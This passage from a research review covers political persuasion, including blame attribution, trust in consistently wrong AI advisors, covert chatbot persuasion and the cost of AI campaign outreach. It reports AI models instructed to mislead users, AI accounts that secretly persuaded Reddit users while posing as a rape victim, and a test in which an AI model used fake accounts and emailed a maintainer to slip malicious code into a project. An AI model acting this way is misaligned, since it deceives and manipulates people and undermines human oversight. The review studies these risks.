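It is less certain that the roads made anyone loyal. Storm troopers had stood guard at the voting booths in November 1933, and people may have voted for Hitler the following August out of fear. Voigtländer and Voth found no link between road construction and electoral fraud, but they accept that a government able to finish a huge project may also have looked more dangerous to oppose. They think persuasion is more likely because the regime later became so popular.

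Earlier political commitments mattered, though in a different way than they did for Nazi radio and antisemitism. Roadbuilding won the most votes in Catholic areas, which had typically been sceptical of the Nazis, and in areas that had supported moderate parties. It won fewer in communist strongholds. It also won more votes in German states with a history of unstable government, where people may have welcomed a regime that got things built.

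### Agreeing on the facts but not on the blame

German radio told listeners whom to credit for the recovery, but partisans in a democracy often decide this for themselves, according to *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan Motivated Reasoning* (Bisgaard, 2019). In four randomised experiments in the United States and Denmark, people on both sides revised their views of the economy in response to the same news, but disagreed about who deserved the credit or blame.

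The process has four steps:

1. News arrives that the economy has improved or worsened.
2. Supporters and opponents of the government both change their view of the economy to match the news.
3. They decide how far the government is responsible. Its supporters credit it with an improvement but blame a slump on something else, such as the world economy. Its opponents do the reverse.
4. Opinions of the government change most among the people whom the news suits.

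Suppose that news moves everyone's rating of the economy by 20 points (an invented number), and that each person's opinion of the government changes by 20 points times the share of responsibility they assign to the government.

| Invented figures | Change in view of the economy | Government's share of responsibility | Change in opinion of the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good news, supporters | +20 | 80% | +16 |
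| Good news, opponents | +20 | 20% | +4 |
| Bad news, supporters | −20 | 20% | −4 |
| Bad news, opponents | −20 | 80% | −16 |

Good and bad news each widen the gap between the two sides by 12 points, although everyone accepts the facts equally. A researcher who asked only about the economy would report that both sides changed their beliefs in the same direction and by the same amount, while one who asked only about the government might conclude that its supporters had ignored the bad news.

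Bisgaard also found that people judged arguments about responsibility by which side the arguments favored, much as Taber and Lodge found for arguments about gun control. This suggests that when people agree on the facts, they can shift their motivated reasoning to a question that facts settle less easily. Even economists who accept the same growth figure can disagree about how much of that growth a government caused.

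*An Outbreak of Selective Attribution* reports the same split during the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Democrats and Republicans came to see the crisis as more serious at nearly the same rate, but Democrats increasingly blamed Trump while most Republicans did not. But the paper offers a different explanation. People who already think a president is competent may sincerely expect a bad outcome to have another cause, much as someone who trusts their mechanic blames a breakdown on the car's age. The paper's evidence supports this explanation better than the idea that people want to protect their party.

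The two explanations are hard to tell apart because party loyalty presumably shapes views of a president's competence, but the two suggest different remedies. If people are protecting their party, better evidence about responsibility may just lead them to another excuse, whereas enough bad outcomes should eventually change an honest belief about competence.

In the dissertation *Perceiving the Unobservable* (2016), which led up to the experiments, Bisgaard found that these explanations depend heavily on how party leaders talk about the economy. The dissertation also provides some evidence that people's views of the national economy responded to what they saw near their homes, as well as to news. Even so, they assigned credit and blame selectively.

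### An assistant that is always wrong

People can also learn from experience whether to trust a persuader. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do this with AI. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an "advisor", usually an OpenAI model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

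Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback. The table shows how many took the model's side after the fifth conversation.

| Fifth question | Correct answers shown? | Model always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
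| One the participant had right and was sure about (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| One the participant had right and was sure about (experiment 3) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

A bad record made the model much less persuasive when participants saw the correct answers. When they didn't see them, a model that had been wrong four times was about as persuasive as one that had always been right, and the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The third experiment is the best test of feedback because the researchers assigned feedback at random within one study.

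Some people would have switched sides anyway, particularly on questions they were unsure about. For a participant with confidence c in their first answer, where 0 is a pure guess and 1 is certainty, the researchers put the chance of this at

(1 − c) ÷ 2.

In the first experiment, average confidence on the fifth question was about 0.21, which gives roughly 40%. The model with a record of four errors persuaded 61%, well above that level. Participants rated this model's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so many followed advice from a source they said they distrusted.

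People who received no feedback still noticed some of the model's errors. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, the model talked them out of a wrong answer 81% of the time, but out of a right answer only 48% of the time. They rejected about half of its false arguments, yet they did not become more sceptical of the next one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

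Liu, Salvi and colleagues found that quiz takers did become more sceptical of Claude after confidently rejecting one of its false arguments. This may be because they could earn money for correct answers, whereas Jones and colleagues offered no such reward.

Participants who knew that the model was usually wrong still did not know why. Those who had seen it fail every time thought honest mistakes were about as likely as the true explanation, which was that someone had instructed it to mislead them. The distinction matters in an influence campaign because people who suspect a hostile purpose have reason to stop listening, but they may just ask again if they suspect only a mistake.

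A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors and gave every participant feedback. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. Human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference small enough to be chance. An AI may therefore lose more influence than a human when people can see its errors. There was less evidence that it could build trust gradually, since people already followed it readily in the first conversation. A campaign might therefore gain little by giving honest advice for months before it starts lying.

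The conversations were short and about questions with definite answers, and the participants in the first three experiments were psychology students. Jones and colleagues are unsure whether the results apply to politics or ethics, where people's views are part of their identity. Feedback is also rarer there, because people can't look up the correct answer to a question such as whether a tax cut caused a recovery.

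### Beliefs, loyalty and blame

The four cases suggest that evidence can change what people believe without changing their loyalties or whom they blame. Fox viewers thought less of Trump's record but did not change their votes. Bisgaard's partisans accepted the economic news but did not hold their own side responsible for it. Jones's participants rejected some false answers but kept trusting the advisor that gave them.

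Votes did change in the motorway case, but they changed where radio told people whom to credit. Bisgaard's partisans assigned responsibility in their own side's favour. A fact affects people's loyalties only through some account of who was responsible, and a campaign can try to supply that account even when it can't hide the fact. This reading fits all four cases, but it remains a hypothesis because no single study tested it and the cases differ so much in period, audience and outcome.

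We don't know how far this applies to campaigns run by AI. Chatbots can argue either side of a question with selected facts, so one could plausibly concede that prices have risen and spend the conversation arguing that the government isn't to blame. It could also tailor the excuse to each person within hours of the news. But none of the four studies tested whether an AI can redirect blame, or whether its excuses would add anything to those that party leaders and friendly media already provide. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the model argued about the answers themselves, and participants could agree with it without going against a group they were loyal to.

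Researchers could test this by giving supporters of a government the same accurate report of bad economic news. Some would then talk to a chatbot that blamed the government, some to one that blamed outside events, and the rest to one that discussed a neutral topic. If the three groups had the same view of the economy but different views of who was responsible, the chatbots would have changed the political effect of the news without disputing any of it. A follow-up after more bad economic news would show whether people still accepted the excuse.

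## From experiments to everyday use and real campaigns

Outside a paid study, an AI can persuade people only if they happen to talk to it about the relevant subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested how much difference this makes, using a chatbot that quietly argued against its users' views whenever the subject arose. Over eight weeks, the chatbot had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. Real campaigns that used AI have also struggled to reach people, and there is little evidence about whether they changed the minds of those they reached.

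### Eight weeks with a hidden persuader

Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot. Whenever the conversation turned naturally to an economic policy, it argued against the person's initial view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

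| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a yes/no policy question (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

If the three groups were about the same size, chance could move the difference between two of them by about 0.09 standard deviations in either direction, and by less after adjusting for people's starting views. The hidden arguments may therefore have had no effect, or an effect two or three times as large as the estimate, but they are very unlikely to have had as large an effect as the open conversation.

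### Why the hidden arguments did so little

The simplest explanation is that the policy rarely came up. Many people who ask chatbots about recipes, homework and spreadsheets may go eight weeks without mentioning a particular tax or tariff. If hidden conversations worked exactly as well as open ones but only about 9% of people ever had one, the average effect would still be 0.034 (0.034 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 0.09).

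Another possibility is that the policy came up often but the arguments were weak. A chatbot hiding its persuasive aim also has to answer the user's question, so it can't use seven turns to list facts for the side it is promoting. The average effects fit either explanation.

A fairer test would compare everyone who raised the policy with the hidden persuader to everyone who raised it with the unmodified chatbot. Comparing people who often discussed the policy with people who rarely did would not settle the matter, because people who like talking about economics differ from others in many ways. But neither chatbot had argued about the policy before the user first mentioned it, so the people who raised it with each chatbot should be alike. If 30% of users had raised it, for example, the effect among them would be 0.034 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 0.11 standard deviations. That is less than a third of the open conversation's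 effect, and would suggest that the hidden persuader's arguments were weak as well as rare.

Secrecy itself probably didn't weaken the arguments, since the persuasive chatbots in the UK study of 19 models also hid their purpose. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the warning about persuasion reduced the effect on all 60 issues tested, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. *Just the Facts* detected no such loss and estimated at least a 97% probability that a chatbot kept at least half of its effect after announcing its purpose. On this evidence, a persuader that hides its purpose should do at least as well as an open one, provided it can make the same case.

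An experiment on writing assistants also suggests that AI can influence people during an ordinary task. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes a study in *Science Advances* in which 2,500 people consulted an AI while writing about subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. The researchers had set the AI to favour one side. Participants' views moved towards that side, and they moved more than when participants read similar suggestions as fixed text. Warnings about the bias did not prevent the shift.

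Unlike Kalla's participants, these writers could not choose their subject, so they all saw the AI's arguments. This makes it more likely that a shortage of relevant conversations explains Kalla's result. But people who write an essay with an AI's help may also persuade themselves as they write, unlike someone who asks a passing question about tariffs.

Fading could also explain part of the gap. The open conversation came at the end of the eight weeks, whereas the hidden arguments could have come at any time. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of the effect remained after a month. At that rate, a hidden argument with an effect of 0.36 standard deviations in the fourth week would have an effect of about 0.14 by the end. That is still four times the effect Kalla found, so fading alone can't explain the gap.

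The experiment gives good evidence that people were not simply unwilling to reconsider the policy. The third group came from the same pool of participants, and one conversation shifted their answers by 21 percentage points. However, someone who wants help with a household budget may still ignore a political aside that they would have considered in a discussion of politics. An economic policy is also a weaker test of group commitment than a presidential candidate or a faith, so the result doesn't show how a committed audience would respond to either approach.

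### From messages sent to minds changed

Political campaigns face the same difficulty in getting people to listen. A rough estimate of how many minds a campaign changes for some length of time multiplies four numbers:

people reached × share who engage × persuasive effect × durability.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* gives real figures for the second number, from campaigns that used chatbots to text voters before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Vector Political, a Democratic consulting firm, had sent over 3 million texts, and about 1.2% of them led to conversations (more than 35,000). Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and got about 400 conversations, or 1.7%.

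Suppose a campaign uses a chatbot to text a million voters, and 1.2% of them reply. Each conversation raises the voter's chance of supporting the campaign's policy by 10 percentage points, and 40% of that effect remains a month later. The table compares this campaign with an imaginary paid study of the same size, in which everyone talks to the same chatbot.

| | Text campaign | Paid study |
|---|---|---|
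| People reached | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who engage | 1.2% | 100% |
| Conversations | 12,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Supporters gained at first | 1,200 | 100,000 |
| Supporters gained after a month | 480 | 40,000 |

The chatbot is equally persuasive in both columns. Doubling its persuasive effect would leave the campaign with 960 extra supporters after a month, while raising the reply rate to 5% would leave it with 2,000. If the campaign needed the change to last ten months, it would have 180 extra supporters if only 15% of the effect remained, as Hackenburg and colleagues found in their contest between AI and human experts.

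Multiplying averages like this can mislead, because the people who reply are not typical. A voter who already likes the candidate may be more willing to chat than one from the other party, who may just delete the text. For a strongly committed audience, refusing to listen could therefore matter more than resisting the argument. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion does not examine whether people consider such outreach legitimate, which may affect whether they reply.

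The same arithmetic is less reassuring when applied to a company that owns a popular chatbot, because its users come to it every day and it doesn't have to buy an audience. If 50 million voters used a chatbot that argued as Kalla's did, and the estimated effect of 1 percentage point was real, half a million people would change sides on the policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That follows for campaigns that have to find listeners. For a company with tens of millions of users, the danger depends on whether the true effect is closer to 1 point or to zero, and the experiment was too small to show which.

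### What a persuaded voter costs

Campaigns also have to consider cost. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbots with advertisements on the cost of persuading voters. It follows the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps, in which people must first receive a message and then accept it.

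For the second step, the researchers ran two survey experiments with more than 10,000 Americans. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued to one group that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state tuition at state colleges, while another group watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. In the second, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage.

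For the first step, they measured the cost of getting someone's attention. They bought Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and $199.74 produced 55 conversations. In another round, they offered people $1 to take part. They also calculated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, and compared all three costs with that of unskippable YouTube video advertisements.

| Method | Cost per person | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
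|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Each final figure is the cost per person divided by the effect. For the YouTube advertisement, the effect of 0.05 percentage points is 0.0005 voters per viewer, so the final figure is $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per voter.

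AI looks cheaper here mainly because of two assumptions. The researchers had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would carry over to YouTube. The median answer was 14%, but the calculation uses the lowest, 1%. It also assumes that a chatbot keeps 100% of its effect outside the survey. With the median answer, the advertisement's lasting effect would be 0.7 percentage points and its cost per persuaded voter would fall to

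$0.05 ÷ 0.007 ≈ $7.

If chatbots lost as much of their effect, their cost would rise from $48–$74 to about $340–$530. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, partly because people who came through Meta seemed less willing to engage than those on Prolific. Their figures show how to compare the two methods but don't establish that AI is cheaper.

A "persuaded voter" in this calculation is also someone who comes to support in-state tuition, which is very different from changing their vote.

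Chen and colleagues doubt that campaigns could do this on a large scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1 on Meta, only 73 sent the chatbot two or more messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000, and probably fewer, because people tend to respond more readily to a university than to other sponsors. More recent models may be more cost-effective. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots persuaded about 50% more people than a campaign video on the same tuition policy. That would cut the cost per persuaded voter by about a third, but it would not make people more willing to start a conversation.

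### What campaigns and investigators can count

The campaigns that used chatbots to text voters in 2026 know how many people replied and how long they kept replying. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told CBS News that 10% to 20% of those who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. That is far longer than the typical conversation in a paid experiment, although a conversation by text may include long pauses. Convos.ai, which runs such chatbots, also has its system score each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign).

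This score is an AI's estimate of where someone stands after a conversation, without a control group for comparison. Vector trains its chatbots in deep canvassing, the strategy that persuaded people least in the UK study. Long, friendly conversations may therefore not mean that many people are changing their minds. Campaigns can still use these conversations to learn what voters care about. Parsi called many of the people the system rated as strong opponents.

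In investigations of covert influence operations, AI companies can find accounts that use their models to write propaganda, and research firms can trace the posts on social media. The table gives examples from CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026).

| Operation | Who reported it | Output | Reach or engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian-linked articles, mostly on relations between the US and Iran | OpenAI | About 100 articles under invented writers' names since July 2025 | No figure given |
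| Doppelgänger, backed by the Russian state | Alethea | More than 150,000 posts on X, from more than 50 fake accounts | Boosted by over 1,000 automated accounts |
| Three China-linked groups of accounts on X | Graphika | No figure given | Attention mostly from within their own circles |

None of these figures measures belief. The number of articles published doesn't show how many people read them, and engagement counts can mislead because automated accounts boosted Doppelgänger's posts. CNA's account doesn't show how much AI contributed to each operation, so we can't tell from these figures whether AI made any of them more effective.

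Low engagement from real people is still informative, because posts that hardly anyone outside an operation sees can't have persuaded many people directly, however well an AI wrote them. High engagement would be harder to interpret, because people share things they already believed and things they find ridiculous. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that most small operations probably fail to reach an audience, but that they can have more influence if a politician or social media personality shares their content. An investigator who counts only views of the original posts would miss that added influence.

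### Is AI persuasion missing or hard to see?

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in experiments, its effects should be visible by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending but lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Few voters replied to text chatbots. Foreign operations have had little success either. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Tadepalli attributes the gap to the artificial conditions of experiments, in which volunteers agree to pay attention and treat the AI as a trustworthy source.

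The election result is the weakest part of this argument, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. At $100 per persuaded voter, $187 million would win over about 1.9 million people. Since Republicans did 90% of the spending, their net gain would be about 1.5 million, or 1.5% of an electorate of 100 million. Nobody could detect a gain that small when the polls were wrong by four points. The advertisements also used AI mainly to make pictures and videos, some of them too absurd to believe, so we can learn little from them about an AI that argues in conversation.

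The evidence about reach is better, though some of it is old. OpenAI's first report is from 2024, before most of the models in the recent experiments existed. The replies to text chatbots are from 2026 and directly support Tadepalli's explanation.

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion but accepts that the effects in experiments are real. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. Kalla's experiment, published after both articles, supports the point about attention better than the point about existing opinions, which the open conversation changed quite easily.

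One answer to this scepticism is that campaigns have barely started using chatbots. Katie Harbath, a political consultant who used to work for Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns still seemed to be experimenting with text chatbots. Early failures may only mean that campaigns have not yet learned to use them. Chen and colleagues expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots and it becomes easier to draw them into persuasive conversations.

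Small effects are also very hard to detect in a real campaign. Parsi's campaign could have tested for them by texting a randomly chosen half of a long list of voters and later surveying everyone on it. If 1.7% had replied and each conversation had raised support by 10 percentage points, support would have been only 0.17 points higher in the half that got the texts. To detect that reliably, the campaign would have needed more than a million people in each half. The absence of visible effects is good evidence against large shifts across the electorate, but not against small ones. Undiscovered operations are also missing from the record. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that some attempts to influence the midterms might be discovered only much later, and that people who were targeted have reasons to keep quiet.

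Covert AI persuasion seems to have worked outside a survey in at least one case. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Linch, the accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing minds. In an OpenAI test, hired raters had placed arguments by the same model, GPT-4o, at about the 78th percentile. One account posed as a rape victim, and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a public outcry. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the accounts' tactics.

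The two percentiles are not directly comparable, because one is based on raters' judgments of argument quality and the other on forum users' reports that they had changed their minds. People who post on r/ChangeMyView have also asked for opposing arguments, so the accounts did not have to win their attention, which is the obstacle Tadepalli and Simon emphasise. Linch knows of this result but gives more weight to how few effects are visible elsewhere, and guesses that AI is between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense.

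An AI sometimes needs to persuade only one person. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project. It submitted the code from one fake account, endorsed it from another and emailed the person who decided what to accept. People on the project stopped it, so this attempt failed too. But the low reply rates of mass campaigns are a poor guide to whether such attempts will succeed, because the persuader can concentrate on one person whose job is to read what it sends.

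Levy and colleagues also surveyed eight experts about five imagined cases of this kind, and the experts disagreed much as the writers on elections did. Those who gave low estimates of the risk tended to stress practical obstacles, such as avoiding detection, while those who gave high estimates assumed that the AI had overcome these and focused on how persuasive it would then be.

### Testing influence over months

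Levy and colleagues expect that influencing people on questions where they already have strong opinions will take longer, perhaps many interactions. If this assumption is right, a single conversation can't show how far an AI could eventually move a committed person. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives a reason why influence might build up. A politician who has received good advice from an assistant for months may trust it enough to accept a false claim without noticing anything unusual. That argument concerns AI systems more capable than people at nearly every kind of remote work, and it relies on imagined scenarios rather than experiments. Jones and colleagues found little sign that trust grew gradually in their quiz experiments, but those lasted only five conversations.

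Kalla's experiment is a step towards the tests needed to address these arguments. Whether eight weeks is long enough depends on how quickly the effects fade. An effect that shrinks by 60% in a month loses about a fifth of its remaining size each week. Suppose a chatbot makes one argument a week, each argument moves someone by 1 point, and a fifth of the total fades between arguments. The total would reach 4.2 points after eight weeks and eventually level off at 5. On these assumptions, a longer study would find little additional effect.

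However, the ten-month follow-up suggests that fading slows down. About 15% of the effect remained, whereas a steady loss of a fifth every week would have left almost nothing. If such remnants add up, a year of weekly arguments would leave about 52 × 0.15 ≈ 8 points from the remnants alone. A study of a year or more could therefore reveal influence that eight weeks did not, provided the subject came up every week.

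Researchers could find out why hidden persuasion is weak by randomly assigning chatbots either to wait for the user to mention the policy or to bring it up once a week. Within each group, they would randomly assign some chatbots to slip a single remark into an answer and others to argue at length. If bringing the policy up made a large difference even with a single remark, the main cause would be a lack of opportunities. If only long arguments worked, the cause would be weak arguments.

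Such a study would need about 13,600 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, or perhaps half as many if researchers adjusted for participants' starting views. Detecting a difference of that size between strong and weak partisans would take about four times as many people. Most universities could not recruit this many participants, but a company with millions of users easily could.

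Companies also hold most of the records of how people use chatbots. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) suggests studying these records over long periods, including conversations that users donate. Researchers could then see how often people discuss politics with a chatbot and whether their language or opinions shift, under more natural conditions than in any experiment. To show that the chatbot caused a shift, researchers would still have to assign its behaviour at random and decide how much they could tell users beforehand without biasing the results.
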